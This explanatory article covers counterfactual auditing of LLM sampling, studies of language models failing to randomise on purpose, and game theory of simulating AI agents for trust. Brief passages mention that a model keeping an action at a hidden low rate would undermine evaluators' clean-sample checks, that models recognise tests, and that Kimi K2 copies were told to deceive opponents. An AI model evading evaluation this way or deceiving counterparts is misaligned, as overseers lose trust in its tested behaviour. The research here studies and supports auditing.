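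In the earlier example, the noise was −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, and the second token was chosen because it had the highest score, 2.50. Suppose the agent approves a refund if it chooses this token and refuses if it chooses the first, and that the customer's message contained the word "urgent". Without that word, the first token's logit rises from 2 to 2.8 and the others stay the same. With the same noise, the first token's score becomes 2.61, so the agent would have refused. If the logit had risen only to 2.3, the score would have been 2.11 and the agent would still have approved.

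Suppose an agent can only approve or refuse requests, and the word "urgent" raises its chance of approving from 60% to 70%. Resampling reveals this 10-point effect, but not which approvals depended on the word. With the noise fixed, 60 of every 70 approved requests containing "urgent" would have been approved without it, and the other 10 would have been refused. An auditor who has the noise can tell which group a particular request belongs to, while one who has only the two rates can say that there is a one in seven chance that the word made the difference.

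If nobody saved the noise, the auditor can sometimes recover it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) stores only the state of the random number generator and recreates the noise when needed. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the text alone to sample noise values that would have produced it. Many different values fit the same text, so the method gives a range of plausible alternatives.

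Which token a run would have chosen under a different prompt also depends on how the software draws tokens. In the number-line example, the three tokens had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and a random number of 0.70 selected the second. Suppose a change to the prompt rules out the third token and gives the others 72.5% and 27.5%. On the number line, 0.70 now selects the first token. With Gumbel-max, a run that chose the second token would choose it again if replayed with the same random numbers, because its odds have improved against both alternatives. Both methods produce the same distribution, so resampling can't show which token the run would have chosen, and an auditor has to know which method the server used.

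Fixed noise is most useful for the first decision after a change. Once one token differs, the remaining noise is applied to a different text, so noise that affected the choice between "approve" and "refuse" may now affect the choice between "a" and "the". Shah considers this a hard problem and leaves it for later work. An auditor can keep the noise fixed up to the first changed action, then resample from there to see how often the new path ends badly.

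Fixed-noise tests also require exact control of the model's sampling. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors of commercial services typically don't have this control. Auditors can still resample a hosted agent if its operator gives them the full history and a restorable copy of its tools and data.

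## Can a model act randomly on purpose?

A model that picks its tokens by a weighted random draw cannot necessarily make random choices when a task calls for them. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The sampler follows the probabilities the model computes for the tokens "A" and "B", but these usually reflect which answer is more likely rather than the mix the prompt requests. Because A is more likely, the model may give it a probability of 99%, and the sampler will then pick A 99% of the time.

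*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o was told to choose between A and B with a 70/30 split. It answered A in all 200 trials at temperature 1. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Swapping the two percentages in the prompt changed its answer to B, so the model was not ignoring the instruction.

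In some of the tests, the top answer's logit was 14 higher than the next one's. At temperature 1, the sampler would pick the second answer about once in 1.2 million draws, since e^−14 is about 0.0000008. A 70/30 split would require the gap divided by the temperature to equal ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. That means a temperature of about 17, but the API's maximum was 2.

The problem grows during the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Jang and colleagues measured the share of probability in the wrong place at each training stage of OLMo-2, an open model. It was 0.24 in the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three further stages. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer is the cause. It cannot be the only cause, because the problem also appeared in a Mistral model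 whose published training has no reinforcement learning stage.

Yang and Zhang asked eight models to answer "1" with various probabilities. As the requested probability rose, all of them switched abruptly from mostly answering "0" to mostly answering "1". When the prompt asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured "sun" over "moon" when asked for equal chances, but never chose "sun" when asked to choose it 49% of the time.

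### What predictability costs

In matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. A player who picks each side half the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. If the player picks heads 80% of the time, an opponent who knows this and wants to match can always choose heads, gaining an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points a round. Against a player who picks heads 99% of the time, the average gain is 0.98 points.

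A plan that gives each action a probability is a mixed strategy. Such plans also matter when agents have to decide whether to trust each other. To play one well, a model has to choose the right probabilities and then act on them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested these two steps separately, starting with an asymmetric version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt had used with people in 2001. Each cell gives the players' prizes as multiples of a base amount:

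| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row k, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

Foster set k, the size of Row's special prize, to 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so each must randomize so that the other earns the same on average from either move. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns an average of kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k. The same calculation with Column's prizes shows that Row should play Top half the time, whatever k is. A larger prize for Row should therefore change only Column's play, and if Row plays Top more often as the prize grows, the prize is drawing Row away from equilibrium.

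The six models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each decision was a single round in a new conversation, with imaginary money. The prompt labelled the actions with neutral letters and did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomise. Foster used twelve versions of each prompt to vary the letters and the order of the options. The open-weight models each answered every version 40 times, and the other three each answered every version ten times.

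### Nearly the same choice every time

When the models reasoned before answering and had no randomising tool, all six favoured the move that could win the prize. Playing as Row with k at 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, instead of 50%. Goeree and Holt's human players chose Top 96% of the time.

Averages near 50% could hide the same behaviour. With k at 2, Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Because half of the prompts put Top first, it played Top as Row in half of its replies, which looks like perfect mixing.

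When k was 8, models playing as Column should have chosen Left 12.5% of the time. Gemma 4 (15%) and Haiku (17%) came close, but apparently not by randomizing on purpose. Foster read a sample of their replies and found that those choosing Right mostly cited its larger share in the equilibrium, while those choosing Left cited the players' combined earnings. Sampling had produced different arguments in different runs, and each argument ended in a definite choice. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

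Foster's second task removed the opponent and stated the probabilities, from 1% to 99%, but the models still failed to match them. With reasoning, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. About 65% of Gemma 4's replies appeared to include the result of an imaginary draw, but it never chose the less likely letter.

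Reasoning before answering increased the average gap between Qwen3.8's observed rates and the stated probabilities from 9 percentage points to 18. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 roughly halved the gap for its immediate answers, but at 1.5 about 15% of its replies were unusable. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter when it answered immediately, even at a temperature of 1.5.

### Memory of past choices

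Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row, with their earlier choices listed in the prompt. When told to choose each letter half the time, five models moved to within 5 percentage points of 50% by switching letters after 80% to 99% of their decisions. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would gain between 0.6 and 0.98 a round, about as much as against a player who favours one side.

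The sequences were also too even. All 48 sequences from Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each letter, although a fair coin gives five heads in ten tosses only 25% of the time. When the target was one third, Gemma 4 chose the letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would do so in about 12. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026) compares models' tendency to avoid repetition to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after several reds at roulette.

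### What a random number repairs

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. To choose A 70% of the time, a model can request a number and answer A if it is below 0.7. In the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. With this many replies, even perfect sampling would be off by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

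In the game, the tool helped less because some models often did not use it. To measure what remained exploitable, Foster chose the opponent's best action from half of the replies to each prompt and tested it on the other half. The last two columns show how much this raised the opponent's earnings above the equilibrium level, averaged over both roles and all values of k:

| Model | Top as Row, k = 8, no tool | Top as Row, k = 8, with tool | Decisions using the tool, k = 8 | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
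|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 74% | 56% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 99% | 2% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 93% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when k was 2, but hardly ever when one action offered a large prize. Nemotron nearly always used it, but with the wrong probabilities, playing Left as Column 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. Foster therefore recommends that anyone who knows the right probabilities should give them to the model along with the tool.

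### Other tests of models as random number generators

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested a security agent that had to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not learn a pattern in its choices. An attacker who picks the least-inspected server succeeds 75% of the time against an agent that chooses perfectly at random. Against three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, such an attacker succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, because each model almost never inspected at least one of the servers.

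Two larger studies in 2026 measured a wider range of distributions. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions, such as the bell curve. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models passed on no distributions and the other passed on one. A model can compensate for an uneven start within one long list, but not across separate requests, because it can't see the earlier numbers.

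*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 problems, including word problems and short programs with a random result. It compares a model's 100 separate answers to each problem with 10,000 correct samples. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed 32.6%. Zhao, Du and Wang found near-total failure with separate requests, but their test was stricter. It used ten times as many answers, and a model failed if the mismatch had less than a one in 100 chance of arising by luck, compared with one in 10,000 in *UnpredictaBench*. The number of answers matters because a few plausible ones reveal very little about the distribution they come from. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 98% of the *UnpredictaBench* problems when the test used two answers and 4.7% when it used 100.

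The studies also show that higher temperature and more reasoning can help a particular model, but that neither is dependable. Nemotron-3 Super's average score on text and code problems rose from 5% at temperature 0.1 to 40% at 1.2, but Gu and colleagues found no temperature at which their models sampled correctly. Reasoning slightly improved most scores in *UnpredictaBench* but made Qwen3.8 more predictable in Foster's task.

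Newer models are not clearly better at acting randomly. GPT-5.4 passed 15.2% of the problems in *UnpredictaBench*, fewer than the older GPT-4o (23.9%) and the tiny Qwen3.5 2B (17.7%). The models Foster tested are more recent and still made nearly the same choice every time. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Developers could probably reduce the weakness by training for it. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models on requests for random numbers. This typically cut their errors by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution not in the training data. Some of the models became worse at arithmetic.

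### String Seed of Thought

A prompt can also turn the sampler's randomness into a deliberate random choice. In the String Seed of Thought method (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the model first writes a random string and then calculates its choice from the string. Suppose it has to choose A 70% of the time and writes "k7Q". The ASCII codes for these characters are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders from 0 to 6 mean A and the rest mean B, the model answers A.

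The characters themselves need not be evenly distributed, because adding many of them cancels out most of the bias. Suppose each character independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code. The chance that the sum of n codes is even is:

(1 + (1 − 2 × 0.7)^n) / 2

This is 30% for one character but 50.005% for ten, which is almost the same as a fair coin. Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version of this result.

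They tested the method on five models. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, it cut DeepSeek-R1's error by 98%, to about the level of a pseudorandom generator. GPT-4o's error fell by 92% but was still about five times that level. DeepSeek-R1 also played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that search for patterns in an opponent's moves. With the method, it roughly broke even on average, although the programs had access to all previous moves and the model did not. It did worse when simply prompted to choose randomly.

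Jang and colleagues found that prompts with a step-by-step sampling procedure barely helped GPT-4o, probably because the procedure relied on the model to come up with a random number directly. When they asked GPT-4o for a number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. If a model instead writes a long string and calculates its choice from that, the calculation can combine many small random choices, unless the model uses only the first character. Models with fewer than about eight billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong.

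The method still depends on the sampler. At temperature 0 on a deterministic server, a model given the same prompt would write the same string and make the same choice every time.

### Forecasting a model that tries to be unpredictable

Observers can often forecast a model's choices even when the task calls for unpredictability. When Haiku, Luna and Gemini played without the tool, Foster's simulated opponent raised its earnings against them by 16% to 26% using only five earlier replies to each prompt. Observing one copy of a model also helps predict other copies. When playing as Row with k at 8, two copies given the same prompt made the same choice 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium. But the observer needs to know the exact prompt, because changing the order of the options can reverse the choice.

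An overseer should also know whether an agent has access to a randomising tool. Someone who had watched Haiku play Row without one would predict Top. That prediction would be right 95% of the time without the tool, but only 55% of the time with it. An agent that can run code may be able to generate its own random numbers, but the results are not always random. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run Python code, the models kept getting the same numbers, probably because the software restarted the generator from a fixed seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, though Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

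Recording the tool's output makes such choices much easier to check afterwards. In about 99% of decisions in Foster's task with stated probabilities, Haiku, Luna and Gemini followed the rule of choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. In the rest, they followed an equivalent rule. An auditor with the log can therefore see why the agent made a particular choice, but would need the tool's seed to predict it.

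If a model could keep some action at a chosen low rate, evaluators could conclude less from clean samples, including when they apply the rule of three.

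## Simulation, trust and commitment between agents

A predictable player loses at matching pennies, but predictability can help an agent when trust matters, because others will rely on it only if they can tell what it is likely to do. People make their promises credible with contracts, deposits and reputations. The owner of an AI agent can also let others run a copy of it before dealing with it. Whether this creates trust depends on whether the copy shows what the agent will do this time or only how often it takes each action.

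### A loan to Bob

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study this question with a trust game. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which he would use to make a profit of $40,000. An AI agent acts for Bob. If it cooperates, it repays the loan and gives Alice half of the profit. If it defects, it keeps her money. The table gives the payoffs to Alice and then Bob, in thousands of dollars:

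| | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bob, he earns more by defecting. She therefore walks out in every equilibrium, and both get nothing, although both would prefer 20 each.

Suppose Bob lets Alice simulate his agent before she decides, which lowers her payoff by 2. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns which action the agent will take, including the result of any random draw, while with mixed-strategy simulation she learns only the probability of each action. If an agent chooses randomly between rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, an opponent with pure-strategy simulation wins every round, while one with mixed-strategy simulation learns nothing useful.

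### When simulation reveals the action

With pure-strategy simulation, Alice trusts the agent if she sees it cooperate and walks out if she sees it defect. In equilibrium, Bob varies which agent he sends, and Alice varies whether she checks it. If Bob always sent a cooperating agent, Alice could save 2 by trusting him without checking, and if she always did that, he would send a defecting agent.

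Let d be the share of the time that Bob sends a defecting agent. Alice's average payoffs are:

blind trust: 20(1 − d) − 100d = 20 − 120d

simulation: 20(1 − d) − 2 = 18 − 20d

These are equal when d is 2%, and Alice then earns 17.6 either way. A cooperating agent earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice simulates it. A defecting agent earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If Alice trusts blindly 20% of the time and simulates the other 80%, both agents earn Bob an average of 20, so he is indifferent between them.

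Both are much better off than without simulation, but the bad equilibrium remains. If Alice is sure that Bob will send a defecting agent, she would learn nothing new by simulating it, so she walks out without paying for a simulation.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses pure-strategy simulation more generally and proves that when a player simulates only some of the time, the information must be worth exactly what it costs. Here, simulation saves Alice 100 in 2% of cases, which is worth 2. Lowering this cost need not make simulation more common. If it fell to 1, Bob would defect only 1% of the time and Alice would earn 18.8, but she would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate keeps Bob indifferent.

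The 2023 paper also shows that pure-strategy simulation helps both players whenever a binding promise by the simulated player would do so, apart from special cases such as tied payoffs. In other games, it may help only one of them. The simulator in the next table chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Simulated player chooses Left | Simulated player chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
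| Simulator chooses Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is always better for the simulated player, so the simulator chooses Down. The simulator gets 2 and the simulated player gets 1. If the simulator always simulates before moving, the simulated player can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will respond with Up. The simulator then gets 1 and the simulated player gets 2. The simulator would be better off unable to simulate, because simulation lets the other player commit to Right.

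### When simulation reveals only the probabilities

Suppose instead that Bob's agent draws its action at random and Alice can learn only the probabilities. If Bob replaces an agent that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice will still trust it after simulating it, since she expects to earn 18.8. Bob's average rises from 20 to 20.8. He can then lower the rate further:

| Cooperation rate | Alice's average if she trusts | After paying for simulation | Bob's average |
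|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

At a cooperation rate of 85%, Alice only just recovers the cost of the simulation. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust Bob, so she will trust any agent that does not lose her money on average from then on. Bob can therefore lower his agent's cooperation rate to 100/120, or 83.3%. This agent also earns him more than a fully cooperative one if Alice trusts blindly.

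Alice now loses 2 on average when she simulates, so she stops. Bob then has no reason to cooperate, and Alice walks out. Both end up with nothing, as they did before simulation was possible.

This result depends on Alice always doing whatever pays best after she has seen the probabilities. If she could bind herself to reject any agent that cooperates less than 99% of the time, Bob would send a 99% agent. The model rules out this commitment because rejecting a 90% agent would cost Alice money.

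The result also requires an agent that can randomise its actions. If Alice knew that Bob could send only deterministic agents, every probability would be 0 or 100%, so she would know the action once she learned the probabilities, and the payoffs would again be 17.6 and 20. Language models randomise poorly, so one told to cooperate five times in six may well cooperate nearly every time, but Bob could have ordinary software make the random choice.

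### How partial trust helps

Alice can restore cooperation if she has a safer way to deal with Bob. Kovařík and colleagues suggest she could secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. With this partial trust, each of them gets 10 if the agent cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25.

If the agent cooperates with probability p, Alice's average payoffs are:

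full trust: 20p − 100(1 − p) = 120p − 100

partial trust: 10p − 25(1 − p) = 35p − 25

Full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when 85p ≥ 75, so p must be at least 75/85, or 88.2%. At that rate, Bob earns an average of 29.4 from full trust. If he lowers p any further, Alice switches to partial trust and his average drops to about 11.8. He therefore stops at 88.2%, which leaves Alice with an average of 5.9 before the cost of simulation.

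In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% agent but sometimes sends one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and then either trusts fully or walks out, and otherwise trusts partially without looking. At a cost of 2, Bob sends the defecting agent 8% of the time, since simulation then saves Alice 25 in 8% of cases. Alice simulates about 31% of the time. The table compares the average payoffs:

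| What Alice can do | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the action | 17.6 | 20 |
| Learn the probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the probabilities, with partial trust available | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Partial trust has this effect only if it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust, Bob values full trust enough to protect it, and his agent cannot tell which kind of trust it has received. If the agent could tell, Bob could send one that always defects on partial trust and cooperates 83.3% of the time on full trust. Alice would then gain nothing from either option, and simulation would again be a waste of money.

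This is an example of a general theorem. If the simulated agent sees the other player's move before it acts, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium better for both players than the equilibria they already had. The theorem covers many ordinary transactions, such as when a customer pays first and the seller's agent then decides whether to deliver.

Simulation can also help when agents need both to trust each other and to agree on one of several ways to cooperate. But the paper proves that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation creates a better equilibrium for both players is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

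Sometimes both players are better off if the draw stays hidden. Suppose Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice could learn the password his agent will draw and steal the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. With mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only that the password is random. Kovařík and colleagues add this problem to the partial trust game and show that mixed-strategy simulation then makes both players better off, while pure-strategy simulation leaves both worse off than they would be without simulation.

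### Programs that simulate each other

So far, only Alice could look. If both sides can inspect each other, cooperation is possible even in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. If neither player can gain by submitting a different program, the pair is a program equilibrium, a term from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, and each gets 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched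 gets at most 1.

This equilibrium is fragile. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code would make two such programs defect against each other. Writing the same rule in another order, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", would have the same effect. Players who write their programs independently would rarely produce identical text.

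Other programs look for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other. But proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, while running the network is much easier.

A program could therefore simulate its opponent and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the loop. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to itself and copies that response.

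When two such programs meet, one of the simulated copies eventually cooperates outright. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up to the real program, so the two programs always cooperate, even if their code looks different. Each player's program and its nested simulations take 1/ε program runs on average, which is 20 when ε is 5%.

Always defecting against this program does not pay if ε is small. The defector gets 3 when the program cooperates outright and 1 the rest of the time:

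3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation whenever ε is below one half. With ε at 5%, the defector gets only 1.1.

Occasional defection also lowers an opponent's average payoff. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, both in simulations and in reality, its average payoff is 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε), which rises with p. With ε at 5%, an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time gets 1.91. In the trust game, Bob could lower his cooperation rate to 83.3% because Alice saw the rate and still found it worth trusting him. Oesterheld's program instead copies one sampled action, so it defects more often when its opponent does.

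The program is slightly exploitable because it cooperates with probability ε against a pure defector. This affects its compatibility with other cautious programs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove would punish a pure defector. It only has to prove that the opponent would defect with high probability, because requiring certainty would exclude programs like Oesterheld's.

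### Shared randomness and joint simulation

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others can set off simulations that multiply without limit. Each simulation starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. When ε is 5%, that average is 1.9, so the expected number of simulations nearly doubles at each level.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always work. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players get 6 each if they all cooperate. The second or third player can gain in the short term by defecting, and to deter this, the other two must punish whichever one did so. If the second and third both defect, the one the first player punishes gets 5 and the other gets 11. If the first player simulates only the second and sees it defect, the first cannot tell whether the second defected first or was punishing the third.

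Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets the number of simulation levels. Each program simulates all the players at every earlier level by passing them shortened versions of the sequence. Because the number of remaining levels is the same for every program at a given level, the process ends, and each program receives the full history of who defected first.

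With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Results like this are called folk theorems. Programs with only private random numbers can still cooperate in many games, including the three-player example. But Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation alone cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's original folk theorem.

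In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), the agents watch one simulation together. A single level of simulation would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents that had watched a simulation would know they were in the real world and would defect. The simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device will not run another simulation and the agents must act immediately.

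Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a deeper level, and an agent that has seen only cooperation considers defecting. With a 1% refusal rate, it has a 1% chance of being in the real world, where defecting would raise its payoff from 2 to 3, and a 99% chance of being in a simulation. If it is in a simulation, the agents one level up will see the defection and defect, as will all those above them, and the real payoff will fall from 2 to 1. On average, defecting changes its payoff by 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98.

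This is the same calculation as in a repeated game where each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real world to the last. Only the last round counts, but no agent knows whether it is in it. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are strategically equivalent, so the folk theorems for repeated games apply here too.

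These theorems also allow bad outcomes. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and one agent could force another to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect owners to take part only if they would do better with the device than without it. The strategy in the example is also unforgiving. If each agent defected by mistake in 1% of its moves, the real agents would see a record without defections only about a third of the time.

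The arrangement depends on agents being unable to tell a simulation from the real world and caring only about real outcomes. Kovarik and colleagues discuss the objection that a capable agent might find an experiment that reveals the difference. Language models already recognise many conventional tests, though realistic simulations are harder to spot.

### What one language model agent can learn about another

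Kovarik and colleagues suggest treating a language model as a program whose architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings determine its output. To simulate an agent built on one, the other side would need all of these, along with the agent's memory and tools. But the companies behind the leading commercial models do not release the weights. An owner may also want to keep the prompt secret, for instance if it contains the highest price the agent may pay. Disclosure is easier for an organisation that wants people to check its decisions. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system that manages its donations.

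Partial disclosure may achieve nothing. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) consider players who can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. The paper proves that the stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are then the same as they would be without any disclosure. If Bob shows Alice his agent's model and prompt but can secretly change its tools, she has no better reason to trust it than before. Testing the agent has the same weakness if it can tell test inputs from real ones.

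Pure-strategy simulation is especially hard with language models. Alice would need the seed and the exact text that the real agent will read, including her own message. Even then, rounding differences could make her copy act differently from the real agent.

Alice usually can't learn the exact probabilities of the agent's actions either, but she can run the agent several times if Bob allows it. Kovařík and colleagues leave this case to future work. The trust game suggests that running the agent several times could work better than knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose Alice runs Bob's agent five times and trusts it only if it cooperates every time. An agent that cooperates 83.3% of the time passes this test 40% of the time, so Bob earns an average of 13.4. An agent that always cooperates earns him 20, more than one that cooperates at any lower rate.

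The rule also makes sense for Alice if she initially thinks every cooperation rate is equally likely. After five cooperative runs out of five, she would estimate the chance of cooperation at 86%, which is enough to trust the agent, but after four out of five she would estimate it at 71%, which is too low. If she became confident that Bob always sent reliable agents, she would again be tempted to skip the test. The test also fails if the agent behaves differently in the real interaction than it did in the test.

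The cost of simulation matters less when the stakes are high. Running a model a few times costs very little compared with a loan of $100,000. If simulation revealed the agent's action and cost $20 instead of $2,000, Bob would send a defecting agent only 0.02% of the time in equilibrium. Mutual simulation takes more computation because it has many levels. At roughly 17,000 tokens per run, the average in *Interlock*, a chain of 20 runs would take about 340,000 tokens for each player. Raising ε to 25% would shorten the average chain to four runs, but the program would cooperate with pure defectors a quarter of the time.

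Errors also build up from level to level. Suppose two agents follow Oesterheld's rule, but each has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake whenever it should copy cooperation. With ε at 5%, they would cooperate only 84% of the time, since each mistake is copied up the chain. With ε at 25%, chains are shorter on average, and they would cooperate 97% of the time. A long chain therefore needs a much more reliable model than a short one.

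### Models that read and write strategies

An agent can also commit itself by writing a short program that acts for it. The other side then has to understand only that program, which takes little compute to run. Early experiments with human-written programs show how hard reading code used to be. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three did not use it and played at random.

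Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

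Models were significantly less accurate on programs that made random choices. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because the researchers found the correct answers by running the programs, and even a model that understood the code perfectly would not know what happened in a particular match. For example, a program that cooperates with a 90% chance in each round does so in all ten rounds only 35% of the time.

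In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and could rewrite them after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The copies told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them. In the first round, the programs often examined the opponent's code as they played. In later rounds they did this much less often, and the models instead adapted their programs to what they had already seen.

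Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the pure score-maximisers always won. Every player could read the shared code in full, but this did not guarantee cooperation.

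In Glass, people and models write strategies in plain language instead of programs. One player at a time either shares 60 units equally or keeps them all, and Claude Opus 4.6 decides which by reading the other player's strategy and then applying that player's own. Of nine strategies, the one that shared with anybody who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping the units scored lowest, at 40.4. When the other two models judged the same 81 pairings, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

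Writing strategies in plain language also leads to a regress when two players will each share only if the other would. Both sharing and both taking are then consistent with their strategies. The judge model chose sharing, but nothing in the strategies determined that choice, so another judge might choose differently. It also helped for a strategy to be easy to understand. One share received made up for about five shares given, so a cooperative strategy that others mistook for a selfish one could lose a lot.

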